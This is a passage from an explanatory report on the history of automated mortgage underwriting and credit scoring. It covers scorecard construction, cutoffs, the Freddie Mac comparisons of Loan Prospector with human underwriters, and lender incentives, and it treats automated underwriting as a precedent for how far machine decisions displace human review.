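# Automated mortgage underwriting and credit scoring as a precedent for machine decision autonomy

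## Who decides on a mortgage: the people, companies and rules involved

Mortgage underwriting means judging whether the risk of a proposed home loan is acceptable. Until the early 1990s, American lenders mostly relied on staff underwriters who read each applicant's file and made the judgment themselves, a practice the trade now calls manual underwriting. Two tools then spread. One was the credit score, a number calculated from a person's credit record that ranks how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments; FICO is the best-known brand. The other was the automated underwriting system (AUS), software that takes the application data and a credit report and returns a recommendation on the loan. Lenders adopted both to help underwriters. Within about ten years, the systems' recommendations decided most applications, although lenders remained formally responsible.

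The history of automated mortgage underwriting bears on how much of a decision people keep when software, including artificial intelligence (AI), can answer a costly question. Judging that requires knowing what people decided before automation, whose rules they followed and whose money they used.

### One application in 1990

Suppose that in 1990 a couple earning $4,000 a month before tax wanted to buy a house for $125,000. They had $25,000 for the down payment and needed to borrow $100,000. They picked a lender and filled in a standard form with a loan officer, the employee who deals with customers. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study of applications from that year, called the procedure that followed "far from mechanical". The loan officer looked over the form and could turn the couple down on the spot. If the loan seemed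 viable, the lender verified their employment and bank deposits, ordered a credit report and commissioned an appraisal of the house.

The file then went to the underwriter, who judged whether the loan was an acceptable risk under company policy. Golibersuch (1995), in a paper on underwriting software, wrote that traditional practice relied heavily on individual experience. According to Zhao's *Underwriting*, a history of the practice from Duke University, the "three Cs" that underwriters assess have changed little since the early twentieth century. Credit is the applicants' record of paying their debts. Capacity is their ability to make the payments out of income and savings. Collateral is the house, which the lender can take and sell if the payments stop.

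Underwriters used two ratios to measure capacity and collateral. The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) divides monthly debt payments by monthly gross income, and underwriters calculated it twice, once for housing costs alone and once for all debts. If the couple's housing costs are $1,100 a month, the first figure is 27.5 percent. Another $400 a month for a car loan and credit cards brings the second to 37.5 percent. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) divides the loan by the value of the home, which gives 80 percent here.

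Munnell and colleagues report the limits that the big loan buyers set at the time: 28 percent of income for housing, 36 percent for all debts, and an LTV of 80 percent unless the borrower also bought mortgage insurance. The evidence for the LTV limit was solid, but the evidence for the DTI limits was much thinner. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a July 1996 Federal Reserve article by Avery, Bostic and colleagues, cites figures on loans made between 1975 and 1983. By the end of 1992, 1.1 percent of the loans with an LTV of 71 to 80 percent had defaulted, compared with 6.2 percent of those with an LTV of 91 to 95 percent.

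The trade called such limits knock-out rules, because an application that broke one could fail whatever else was in the file. The couple pass on housing costs and LTV but exceed the total debt limit by 1.5 percentage points. Accounts differ on how often breaking a limit led to rejection. The blog post *Automated Underwriting*, a 2006 retrospective, says that any major negative was often enough for rejection, regardless of the applicant's other strengths. The Boston data suggest lenders were more flexible. More than half of the applications there exceeded one of the two DTI benchmarks, and more than 80 percent of borrowers had some blemish. Yet lenders turned down only 11 percent of white applicants and about 2.7 times that share of black and Hispanic applicants, so most of the people they approved must have had a flaw in the file.

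The limits probably served as a trigger for closer review. Fannie Mae, one of the big buyers of mortgages, let a lender exceed them if it could show "fully documented compensating factors", so an underwriter who wanted to approve such a loan had to find a reason and write it down. Acceptable reasons included a large down payment, a habit of saving, a record of carrying high housing costs, and good earnings prospects from education and training. If the applicant had a poor credit record, the underwriter might accept letters from creditors or evidence of a misfortune that had since passed. Munnell and colleagues remarked that a computer could probably approve the files without such problems, while the others required judgment.

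That judgment had known weaknesses. Underwriters differed in experience and in their views of what made a borrower risky, so a lender could not be sure that its staff were applying its policy, as Avery and colleagues point out. Mortgage defaults are also rare, and Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) argue in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* that an individual underwriter was unlikely to see enough of them to learn how far a low LTV offsets a high DTI. Discretion could also favour some applicants over others. Munnell and colleagues estimated that black and Hispanic applicants with the same finances, property and neighbourhood as white applicants would have faced a denial rate of 17 percent, compared with 11 percent for white applicants. Minority applicants with spotless files were almost certain to be approved. The gap arose among applicants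 with flawed files, where lenders seemed more willing to overlook the flaws if the applicant was white.

### Who buys the loan, and who loses when the borrower stops paying

Say the underwriter notes the couple's steady jobs and savings and approves the loan. The lender has now tied up $100,000 for as long as thirty years. It can sell the loan to get the cash back and lend again, which is why loan buyers' rules mattered so much to the underwriter.

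The largest buyers of ordinary mortgages were Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two federally chartered companies known as the government-sponsored enterprises, or the enterprises. Congress founded Fannie Mae in 1938 to supply banks with money for home loans, and Freddie Mac in 1970 to compete with it. They keep some of the loans they buy and securitise the rest, which means they pool the loans and sell investors guaranteed claims on the payments. Banks, insurance companies and pension funds also buy mortgages.

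Each buyer published guidelines, often revising them every quarter. *The GE Compliance Checker* (Bynum, Noble and colleagues, 1995) describes how underwriters at a GE mortgage subsidiary used to check a loan against these guidelines by thumbing through a bookshelf of documents, which took thirty minutes to an hour per file. Some points, such as the LTV limit and the type of dwelling, were fixed, but many others were open to interpretation. A lender that read the guidelines too strictly lost a customer whose loan the buyer would have taken, while one that read them too loosely was left with a loan it could not sell.

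Selling the loan also moves the risk. Suppose the couple stop paying after a few years, when they owe $97,000, and the house brings in $90,000 after legal and selling costs. Their own equity has gone first, and this is the protection that a down payment gives. Where the remaining $7,000 falls depends on the arrangements:

- If the lender kept the loan, the lender bears the loss.
- If the lender sold the loan to an enterprise, the enterprise normally bears it, because it has guaranteed the investors their payments.
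- If the couple had made a smaller down payment and bought private mortgage insurance, the insurer would cover the loss up to a limit.
- If they had borrowed through the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the agency's insurance fund would pay. Congress created the FHA in 1934; it insures loans that private lenders make to borrowers with small down payments or weaker credit, and the borrowers' premiums finance the fund. The Department of Veterans Affairs backs loans to veterans in a similar way.
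- If a private firm had securitised the loan without a guarantee, the investors would lose.

Avery and colleagues estimated that the originating lender had shared or transferred the credit risk on nearly three-fourths of 1994 home purchase loans. So the lender that approved a loan usually would not bear the full loss from a mistake. Loan buyers protected themselves with representations and warranties, which are the lender's contractual promises that the loan meets the rules. If the lender has broken one, the buyer can force it to take the loan back.

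### The same application through an AUS

Now suppose the couple applies in 1996 to a lender that uses an AUS, either Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector or Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. The loan officer or a processor types in the income, debts, savings, price and loan amount, and the system adds the credit report. It returns one of two main answers. "Accept" (or "approve") means the loan is eligible without further credit review. "Refer", which Freddie Mac called "caution" on most loans, means a person must underwrite it.

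When Loan Prospector accepted a loan, Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis of its own, as Foote and colleagues explain. Avery and colleagues describe the short human review that remained as mainly verifying the reported information and evaluating the house. The software now weighed credit and capacity, which had been the underwriter's job.

A loan that received a "caution" could still qualify after manual underwriting, according to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025) in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, so neither answer was a refusal. Formally, the system only sorted files into those that needed an underwriter's judgment and those that did not.

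The two systems might have treated the couple's 37.5 percent DTI differently. Freddie Mac had built Loan Prospector on statistics about how past loans performed, and according to a 1996 press account cited by Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, it accepted DTIs as high as 72 percent when other factors were strong. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines, so the extra point and a half could still have counted against the couple there. The lender could not look up the reason for the decision in either system. Manual guidelines were public, but Freddie Mac kept Loan Prospector's formula secret, and lenders could apply it without seeing it.

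### From the first scorecards to today

- **By the 1970s.** Lenders were using scorecards, tables or formulas that give points to each feature of an application and compare the total with a cutoff, for consumer credit such as car loans and credit cards. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Credit Scoring Overview* credits the firm Fair, Isaac with introducing scoring to the financial industry.
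- **1989.** Fair, Isaac brought out the first modern FICO score.
- **February 1993.** Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began running its own system, CLUES, which its developers had modelled on the decisions of expert underwriters.
- **1994–95.** Freddie Mac piloted Loan Prospector with a group of lenders and released it publicly in 1995. Desktop Underwriter went into production in June 1995, by the account of its developers, McDonald et al. (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*. In July and October the enterprises wrote to their lenders to urge the use of credit scores.
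- **About 1997.** Fannie Mae moved Desktop Underwriter to statistical rules much like Freddie Mac's.
- **1998.** A refinancing boom brought lenders more applications than their underwriters could easily handle, and use of the systems rose sharply.
- **2002.** About two-thirds of home mortgages went through one of the enterprises' systems or a private one.
- **2007–08.** Mortgage defaults set off a financial crisis, and the enterprises afterwards demanded that lenders buy back many more faulty loans.
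- **2023.** Lenders underwrote around two-thirds of new US mortgages with the enterprises' two systems. Loan Prospector is now called Loan Product Advisor.
- **2025.** Thirty years after the release of Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae was promoting the use of data on rent payments and cash flow to assess people with little or no credit history, as the National Association of Realtors' *Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter Tool Helps Advance Homeownership* (2025) relates.

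### Aids, deciders and the checks on them

A decision aid informs a person who decides, while a de facto decider's answers settle nearly all cases even though a person or firm is formally responsible. Freddie Mac's Gold Measure Worksheet, a one-page scorecard from the mid-1990s, was clearly an aid, because an underwriter used it to add up a loan's risk points and then made the decision.

An AUS is harder to classify, because the same design can be either. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) states that Countrywide funded the loans its CLUES system approved, with no further review required, and sent the other files to a human underwriter. How much people decide under this design depends on how many files the system approves and on what the underwriter does with the rest. The private mortgage insurer MGIC reported in 1995 that its system approved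 about 30 percent of applications. At that rate people still decide most cases, but at 90 percent they would handle only exceptions, even with the same screen and job titles.

Four checks could catch a wrong answer from an automated underwriting system (AUS). The first is verified data, because the system relies on the information entered, and if an applicant's stated income is false, the recommendation may be wrong too. The second is human review, in which an underwriter reads the referred files and can approve or refuse a loan against the system's recommendation. The third is the accuracy of the model, which has to keep ranking borrowers correctly after lenders and borrowers change their behaviour in response to it. The fourth is regulators, who had a hard task even with manual underwriting. Most files contained some flaw, so nearly any refusal could look legitimate, and Munnell and colleagues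 thought that bank examiners could expect to find only the most flagrant discrimination.

The history of these checks supports two opposite readings of the mortgage precedent for AI. On one reading, buyers demand control where mistakes are costly. Because home loans are large and defaults are expensive, firms with money at stake will insist on referrals, audits and the right to return a bad loan, and they will let software decide alone only as far as its record justifies. If this is right, AI systems will gain autonomy quickly in tasks where mistakes are minor and reversible, and slowly where they are grave. On the other reading, competition and habit remove control. A lender that reviews every file is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and reviewers who repeatedly see the system proved right stop looking hard, so checks become formalities even where the stakes are high.

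Lenders voiced both expectations while the enterprises were building their systems. In American Banker's *What role can artificial intelligence technology play in mortgage underwriting?*, a forum of industry executives, Gregory Samp of Sibley Mortgage said that a person should always be able to reconsider a computer's refusal. Jeff Butler of Countrywide expected the enterprises to tell lenders, in effect, "I'll buy the loan, no questions asked." American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages* had reported that Countrywide was counting on expert systems to handle more applications without more operators, which gave it a reason to welcome such a promise.

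In this argument, "buyer" could mean the lender, which bought the use of the software, or the enterprise, which wrote the software and bought the loan. A lender that wanted tighter control would need more staff and would lose customers, while much of the benefit would go to the enterprise or the insurer.

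## How credit scores and scorecards rate a loan, and how they compared with human underwriters

A lender loses little by acting on a system's answer if the system rates loans at least as well as the lender's own underwriters. Freddie Mac's researchers claimed that statistical models were far better at rating loans than underwriters were. To evaluate that claim, readers need to know how a model uses old loans to rate a new one and how Freddie Mac's models compared with underwriters on a single batch of mortgages.

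### Building a scorecard from past loans

A scorecard is built from loans whose outcome is already known. To build a credit score, according to Avery and colleagues, an analyst takes a large set of credit files and sorts the accounts into "bad" ones, where the borrower fell behind, and "good" ones, which are all the rest. The analyst chooses what counts as bad, which may be a single payment thirty days late or only more serious trouble. The analyst then looks at what each file contained at an earlier date, such as bankruptcies, missed payments and the number of credit lines, and uses statistical analysis to find the weighted combination of these items that best separates the accounts that later went bad from the rest. Federal law prohibits using race, ethnicity or gender in the calculation.

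A mortgage scorecard works the same way but adds facts about the loan and the borrower's finances, such as the loan-to-value ratio, debt-to-income ratio and employment stability.

To illustrate where the points come from, suppose a lender has records of 6,300 old loans, of which 6,000 turned out good and 300 bad. The odds are 20 good loans to each bad one. The lender gives a loan with these average odds a score of 100 and adds 20 points each time the odds double.

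| Past loans | Good | Bad | Odds | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All loans | 6,000 | 300 | 20 to 1 | 100 to start |
| Borrower had no recent late payments | 4,000 | 100 | 40 to 1 | +20 |
| Borrower had recent late payments | 2,000 | 200 | 10 to 1 | −20 |
| Down payment of 20 percent or more | 4,000 | 100 | 40 to 1 | +20 |
| Smaller down payment | 2,000 | 200 | 10 to 1 | −20 |

An applicant with a clean record and a large down payment scores 140, which means odds of 80 to 1 that the loan will be good, or a 1.2 percent chance that it will go bad. An applicant with late payments and a small down payment scores 60, with odds of 5 to 1 and a 17 percent chance of going bad. An applicant with a clean record and a small down payment scores 100, and so does one with late payments and a large down payment. A knock-out rule requiring a 20 percent down payment would refuse the first of these two and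 accept the second, although both carry the same risk.

The general formula is:

ln(odds) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

score = A + B × ln(odds), where B = 20 ÷ ln 2

The x's are the applicant's features, the b's are their weights, and ln is the natural logarithm, which turns multiplying odds into adding points. In the example, B is about 28.9 and A is about 13.6. As a simplification, the table counts each feature separately. If most people with late payments also make small down payments, this penalises them twice for what is partly the same weakness. Analysts therefore estimate all the weights together, usually by regression.

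### Choosing the cutoff

A score only ranks applicants. To use it, a lender has to choose the lowest score it will accept, and the choice depends on money. Let p be the chance that a loan goes bad, G the gain on a good loan and L the loss on a bad one. The expected profit from approving the loan is:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when p is below G ÷ (G + L), or when the odds are better than L to G. In the same illustration, if a good loan earns $2,000 and a bad one costs $20,000, the lender needs odds better than 10 to 1, which is a score of 80. On average it makes about $1,730 on an applicant who scores 140 and $950 on one who scores 100, and it loses about $1,670 on one who scores 60.

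If house prices fall and a bad loan now costs $50,000, the lender needs odds of 25 to 1, and the cutoff rises to about 106. The lender should now refuse applicants who scored 100, although nothing about them has changed. The cutoff depends on a forecast of losses as well as an assessment of the applicant, so a lender can set a bad cutoff even if its model ranks people perfectly. The cutoff also depends on who bears the loss L. A lender that has passed the whole loss to a loan buyer and keeps its fee would profit from approving applicants at almost any score, which gives the buyer a strong reason to set the cutoff itself.

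An automated underwriting system refers files below the cutoff to a human underwriter. Paying for the underwriter's time is worthwhile only if underwriters can identify the good loans among those files.

No credit score cutoff cleanly separates good loans from bad ones. Avery and colleagues obtained data from the credit bureau Equifax on mortgages at three of the largest American lenders, all with payments up to date in September 1994, and counted those that fell at least thirty days behind in the following year. Among 109,433 recent conventional fixed-rate loans, 4.4 percent of borrowers in the lowest score band fell behind, compared with 0.2 percent in the highest. But more than 95 percent of the low scorers paid on time, and 61 percent of the late payers came from the highest band, because it held 94 percent of all the borrowers. The data come from a fairly good year for the economy and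 cover only people whom a lender had already approved, so low scorers whom lenders turned away might have done worse.

### Software that copied the underwriter

Several of the first mortgage systems were expert systems, which encode a specialist's reasoning, usually as rules, instead of using scoring. Countrywide built one, CLUES, to handle rapid growth. Talebzadeh and colleagues regarded underwriting as an art, "intuitive rather than scientific", that each generation of underwriters taught the next, and they set out to put an underwriter's thinking into software.

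*GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) describes software built at General Electric for its mortgage insurance business. The software split each decision into a tree of smaller questions. One question, for instance, was about the applicant's assets and depended on facts such as the down payment and the months of savings in reserve. For each question, an expert underwriter gave her opinion of sample combinations of facts, typically 5 to 10 percent of all possible combinations, and an algorithm found numerical weights that reproduced her opinions. The system passed its answers up the tree until it reached one of four recommendations, from approval to decline, and displayed the reasons on the same screen.

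GE's developers had considered statistical scoring and listed its drawbacks. A score could not easily allow for the mitigating circumstances that are common in a home purchase. It gave the underwriter a number without an explanation, and because it relied on past data, it could not easily account for the company's expectations about the economy. These objections were reasonable. A regression assumes that the future will resemble the years its data came from. With GE's system, risk managers could mark a region's economy as weakening and have applications from there treated differently.

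Golibersuch and colleagues reported that underwriters agreed with 98 percent of GENIUS's recommendations to approve. Agreement with underwriters is a weak measure of success, because a system that copies them closely will also copy their mistakes. GE did have some evidence from actual payments. Loans that underwriters approved after GENIUS had recommended declining them became delinquent at nearly four times the rate of loans it had recommended approving, so the copied expertise did contain information about risk. The comparison doesn't show how a statistical model would have done on the same loans.

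Within a few years the industry turned against expert systems that imitated human underwriters. Foote and colleagues call the approach a dead end. Underwriters' intuitions about marginal files were hard to write down as rules, and defaults were too rare to correct those intuitions. They quote Makuch, an industry professional who wrote in 1998 that developers had copied manual underwriting "without much consideration of whether the manual-underwriting thought process was optimal", and that by 1995 people seriously doubted the systems' accuracy. Fannie Mae had been a leader in this kind of software. The Desktop Underwriter that McDonald et al. described in 1997 already combined rules of thumb with statistics, and Fannie Mae's officials came to accept that any automated underwriting system had to draw on models of actual defaults. The argument for abandoning expert systems depends on evidence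 that the experts judged badly, and most of that evidence comes from Freddie Mac.

### What the default records showed

In American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, said that the company's research in the early 1990s related the performance of actual mortgages to a wide range of underwriting factors. The old guidelines "had some real truth in them", she said, but they gave underwriters no way to offset a weakness with a strength, or to recognize when several moderate risks added up to a bad loan.

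Many lenders doubted that a credit score could help them assess a mortgage. The loan is secured on a house, and economists' leading theory of the time treated default as a financial option that borrowers use once the house is worth sufficiently less than the debt, whatever their record with credit cards.

The records supported a more mixed account, in which default is most likely when a borrower loses income while owing more than the house is worth. A borrower who loses a job but has equity can sell the house and repay the loan, and one who owes more than the house is worth usually keeps paying as long as the income holds up. The LTV indicates how exposed a borrower is to a fall in prices, and the credit score seems to indicate how well they withstand a shock to their finances. In Freddie Mac's modelling, as Foote and colleagues report, borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than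 18 times as likely to go through foreclosure as those above 660. The two risks also compounded each other. Among loans that Freddie Mac bought in the first half of 1994, those with both a low score and a high LTV had a foreclosure rate almost 50 times that of loans with neither, according to figures it gave Avery and colleagues.

The debt-to-income ratio (DTI), on which manual underwriters had set a fixed limit, predicted default only weakly once the models accounted for the other factors. Foote and colleagues attribute this to changes in income, which lead to defaults and are so large for individuals that a low starting ratio gives little protection. A borrower who loses all their income has an infinite DTI, however low it was when the loan was made.

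Freddie Mac publicised the case of Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman in Georgia who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45 percent of her income, which many lenders would have considered disqualifying, but automated underwriting approved her in three days.

The finding about the DTI warrants some caution because the models learned from loans that underwriters had made. Underwriters were supposed to exceed the DTI limit only for borrowers with a documented strength elsewhere. If the data did not record all of those strengths, the high-DTI loans in the files were safer than high-DTI applicants in general, and a model would understate the risk of lending freely to such applicants. The size of this effect is hard to determine. Freddie Mac kept the DTI in its models, and in 2000 listed it among fourteen factors in Loan Prospector, though outside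 the top three.

### The July 1995 letter

Freddie Mac passed the lesson on to lenders before most of them had an automated system. On July 11, 1995, Michael Stamper, its executive vice president for risk management, wrote to the companies that sold it loans and asked them to use FICO scores to decide how hard to look at each borrower's credit record:

- **Above 660:** a basic review.
- **620 to 660:** a more comprehensive review.
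- **Below 620:** a cautious review of every aspect of the credit history. Unless something in the borrower's circumstances excused it, the underwriter should treat the score as strong evidence that the borrower lacked "sufficient willingness to repay".

The letter also let lenders count a score of 720 or more as a compensating factor for a DTI somewhat above the usual guideline, if the underwriter confirmed that the applicant's credit record was excellent. Fannie Mae recommended the same cutoffs that October.

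The score was formally a decision aid, because an underwriter still read every file and could approve a borrower who scored 600. But the underwriter now started with a presumption against that applicant. The wording about willingness was also stronger than the evidence for any one person. In Avery and colleagues' data, the band that corresponded to scores below 621 had a late-payment rate of 4.4 percent on recent conventional fixed-rate loans and 10.9 percent on government-backed ones. Low scorers as a group were more likely to pay late, but most of them paid on time. A loan buyer with thousands of such loans can reasonably act on the group's average, but an applicant can be turned down even though most people with similar scores pay on time. This mattered more as lenders came to treat 620 as a threshold.

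### Three loans on the Gold Measure Worksheet

The worksheet put the same findings on one page. Freddie Mac designed it for Affordable Gold, a programme that it began in 1992 to reach borrowers whom ordinary lending served poorly. The programme allowed smaller down payments and a total DTI of 38 percent, or 42 percent in some cases, instead of 36. Unlike the points of a credit score, the worksheet's risk units count against the applicant, and a loan with 15 or fewer met Freddie Mac's standard. Foote and colleagues worked three hypothetical loans through it, with the units in brackets here:

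| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTV | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| DTI | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Months of payments in reserve | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
| **Total risk units** | **14** | **17** | **15** |
| Against the limit of 15 | passes | fails | just passes |

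An underwriter who enforced the DTI limit would probably have turned down Loan A, whose borrower owes more than half of their monthly income in debt payments, and approved Loan B, whose borrower owes less than a third. The worksheet gives the opposite result for both loans because of the borrowers' credit scores. Loan C has almost no down payment, a high DTI and an interest rate that can rise, but it still qualifies because the borrower has an excellent credit record and five months of savings.

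The three loans suggest that the DTI matters more in the worksheet than Foote and colleagues conclude. Loan A's 30 units for DTI are the largest entry in the table. The gap between the best and worst DTI shown is also 30 units, nearly as wide as the 33-unit gap between a FICO score over 790 and one of 640. The real change was that a very good credit score could now offset about half the units added by a high DTI, whereas under a knock-out rule good credit could not offset a high DTI at all.

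The bands are also coarse. If Loan A's DTI had been 50.5 percent instead of slightly more, its total would have been 2. On any scorecard with bands, an applicant on the wrong side of a cutoff gets a much worse rating for a trivial difference.

### Six months of review against a few hours of scoring

The best-known comparison of a scorecard with human underwriters also used Affordable Gold loans. Straka described it in 2000, and Foote and colleagues retell it. Freddie Mac had bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender through the programme, and its quality-control staff then found that the loans' risk characteristics fell outside its guidelines. Staff scored a sample of 700 with the worksheet in a few hours and rated about half as "investment quality", meaning good enough for Freddie Mac to buy. Underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 files and also passed about half, but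 largely a different half.

Freddie Mac already owned the loans, so it could check both sets of ratings against how the loans performed. Over the first three years, the loans that the worksheet had failed went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those it had passed, and they fell thirty days behind at nine times the rate. The loans that the underwriters had failed performed almost exactly like those they had passed, and Straka described the underwriters' ratings as "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

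The late-payment ratio is more reliable than the foreclosure ratio. Foreclosures are rare, so a threefold difference in a sample of 700 loans over three years may reflect only a few houses. The finding about the underwriters does not depend on either ratio, because they failed to separate riskier loans from safer ones by either measure.

In 2002, Gates, Perry and Zorn rated the same batch with Loan Prospector instead of the worksheet. They ran the loans through Freddie Mac's 1995 rules and again through its 2000 rules, then compared the results with the underwriters' ratings. They counted a loan as seriously delinquent if it fell ninety days behind, and set the average rate for the whole batch at 1.00, so a group at 0.50 became seriously delinquent half as often as the average loan. This report uses the study's breakdown to calculate the figures for loans that Loan Prospector did not accept.

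| Who sorted the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency of accepted loans | Delinquency of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| Loan Prospector, 1995 rules | 44.8% | 0.21 | 1.63 |
| Loan Prospector, 2000 rules | 87.4% | 0.70 | 3.08 |

The loans that the underwriters accepted did slightly worse than the ones they turned down. Loan Prospector, using its 1995 rules, accepted somewhat fewer loans than the underwriters did, and those loans became delinquent at about a fifth of the average rate.

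A conference draft by Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003) reports how loans performed when Loan Prospector and the underwriters disagreed. Under the 1995 rules, 21 percent of the batch were loans that only Loan Prospector accepted, and these had a delinquency of 0.21, the same as the loans that both accepted. Another 27.5 percent were loans that only the underwriters accepted, and these had a delinquency of 1.75. The loans that neither accepted had a delinquency of 1.52.

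The underwriters' opinions added nothing to Loan Prospector's rating. Among the loans it marked "caution", those the underwriters would have approved did no better than those they would not have, and on the raw figures did slightly worse. This matters for referral, because lenders send doubtful files to a person in the hope that the person will find the good loans among them. Later experiments on human discretion test that idea with better designs.

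### How much weight the comparisons can bear

Gates, Waldron and Zorn all worked for Freddie Mac in 2003, and the company sold the automated system that did better in the comparison. It also owned the loans, the payment records and the secret formula. A good result would help its reputation too. Senator Carol Moseley Braun had asked both enterprises for written assurances that automated underwriting would be good for borrowers, and Freddie Mac replied in 1996 with promises about accuracy and fairness. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Study Finds Freddie Mac's Automated Underwriting Less Biased Against Minority Low-Income Applicants* described the 2002 work as potentially pivotal for new class-action suits against the enterprises. These interests do not make the figures wrong. Missed payments are a matter of record, and the gap between 0.21 and 1.75 is too wide to come from favourable rounding.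 But outsiders could not choose a different batch of loans or check the formula, and the company had no obvious reason to publish a comparison in which its system did worse.

The sample is the bigger problem. An underwriter had approved every one of these loans before Freddie Mac bought them, so the applicants whom underwriters found plainly unacceptable were already gone. A second group of underwriters then had to sort the rest. Even a skilled judge will look unskilled on a pool that another judge with the same training has already screened, because the easy distinctions have been made. Freddie Mac's quality staff had also singled out this batch as irregular, and it came from one lender and one programme for borrowers with limited means. The coin-flip result applies to marginal files of this kind, not to mortgage applicants in general.

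Still, lenders said they needed human judgment for marginal files, so the test is a reasonably fair measure of what a second human review adds to a doubtful loan, though not of underwriting in general.

The underwriters also may not have been trying to predict whether borrowers would pay. Reviewers in a quality-control exercise probably check instead whether a loan complies with the buyer's guidelines. If so, the guidelines, including the DTI limits, are partly to blame for the failure. Freddie Mac wrote those guidelines, and it later found from its models that DTI mattered less than the guidelines implied.

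The 2000 rules had the benefit of hindsight. The lender made the loans in 1993 and 1994, and the study followed them to the middle of 2001. By 2000 Freddie Mac had already seen several years of repayments from that period. The 1995 rules lacked this advantage, which makes their result more impressive. The two groups that the 2000 rules marked "caution" are also small, at roughly 60 and 70 loans, so their exact delinquency figures could easily have been different.

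Finally, house prices rose in most of the country for most of the period, so a borrower in trouble could usually sell and repay. This protected the accepted loans, whether a human or the model had accepted them. It also meant that the models' treatment of small down payments and high debts was not tested in the conditions where it would matter most. The comparison is good evidence that Loan Prospector could rank borrowers in ordinary times. But loans made in 1993 and followed to 2001 could not show how large losses would be in a bad time, which is the L in the cutoff formula.

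Independent evidence supports the ranking, though it does not settle how the scores compare with human underwriters. In the Equifax data, which came from outside Freddie Mac, borrowers with low scores also fell behind far more often. At GE, the loans that underwriters approved against the system's advice did badly.

### What Freddie Mac did with the extra accuracy

With a better ranking, a lender can either accept the same number of loans and have fewer defaults, or accept more loans at a risk it already tolerates. The 1995 rules in the table did the first. By 2000 Freddie Mac had moved a long way towards the second, and Gates, Perry and Zorn wrote that it raised accept rates quickly as the tool became more accurate and the company grew more confident in it.

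The table can be used to estimate roughly what portion of the batch's serious delinquencies came from loans each method would have accepted, by multiplying the share of loans it accepted by their relative delinquency. The portion was about 54 percent for the underwriters and 9 percent for the 1995 rules. It was about 62 percent for the 2000 rules, more than for the underwriters, but the 2000 rules also accepted many more loans. If every loan that passed in 1995 would also have passed in 2000, the additional loans had a relative delinquency of about 1.2, worse than both the batch average and the loans the underwriters had accepted.

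This was not necessarily reckless, because most of the additional borrowers paid, and many would otherwise have had to wait for a house or pay more for a loan. The average for accepted loans, 0.70, was still well below the underwriters' 1.04. But it was easy to be safer than the underwriters on this batch. The loans they accepted did worse than average, so accepting every loan would also have been safer.

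Gates, Waldron and Zorn also ran the applications that Loan Prospector received in 2002 through successive versions of its rules. The 1995 rules would have accepted about 52 percent of the applications from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 rules accepted 83 percent. The applicants were the same, so the whole increase came from the rules. Part of it reflects better prediction, which lets a model identify sound borrowers whom an older version would not have accepted, and part reflects a decision to tolerate more risk. The published figures do not separate the two, and lenders who received an "accept" could not separate them either.

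A higher accept rate also left fewer files for underwriters to review. The 1995 rules would have sent them 55 percent of the Affordable Gold batch, and the 2000 rules about one in eight files.

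## How a recommendation became the decision: workload, cost and relief from liability

Lenders could still have had their staff read the files that Loan Prospector accepted, but they stopped doing so, partly because its predictions were better. An "accept" also came with a promise from the company that would buy the loan, and the system became available when lenders could not hire underwriters fast enough to keep up with applications.

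### What an accept was worth to a lender

Freddie Mac (2002), in a press release marking Loan Prospector's twenty-millionth loan, described a typical transaction. A lender or broker entered the credit, loan and property information, and within minutes the system returned "a Freddie Mac purchase decision". The lender could then approve the loan with the buyer's decision already in hand. Under manual underwriting, the lender had decided first, offered the loan for sale afterwards, and risked the buyer disagreeing.

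Suppose a lender could pay an underwriter $100 to read each of 1,000 accepted applications, and the reading would catch eight loans that would otherwise go bad and lose $20,000 each. A lender that keeps its loans would spend $100,000 to avoid $160,000 in losses. A lender that sells its loans to Freddie Mac would spend the same $100,000, but Freddie Mac would avoid the losses. The second lender would also give up its fee on every loan the underwriter turned down, including the sound ones. These figures are invented, but no realistic figures would make the reading profitable for a lender if the buyer bears the losses and cannot recover them from the lender.

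If a loan was rated "caution", the lender had to pay for a manual review before it could sell the loan, and if the underwriter approved it, the lender was responsible for that judgment.

An accept from the software also let lenders sell some loans that would otherwise have been hard to sell. Competing software could apply the enterprises' published manual guidelines, but Loan Prospector's rules were secret and allowed higher debt-to-income ratios. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan explain that a lender could sell certain loans only by running them through the enterprise's system. Even if an underwriter correctly judged a borrower with a debt-to-income ratio of 50 percent to be safe, the lender still needed an accept from the software to sell the loan.

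Many lenders used the automated underwriting systems even on loans they did not mean to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. Some told the trade press that they ran every application through one of the systems and manually underwrote those it did not accept. From 1996, Freddie Mac let lenders use Loan Prospector on jumbo loans, which are too large for it to buy. An accept on a jumbo loan served to certify that the loan met prime-market standards.

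### What the promise covered

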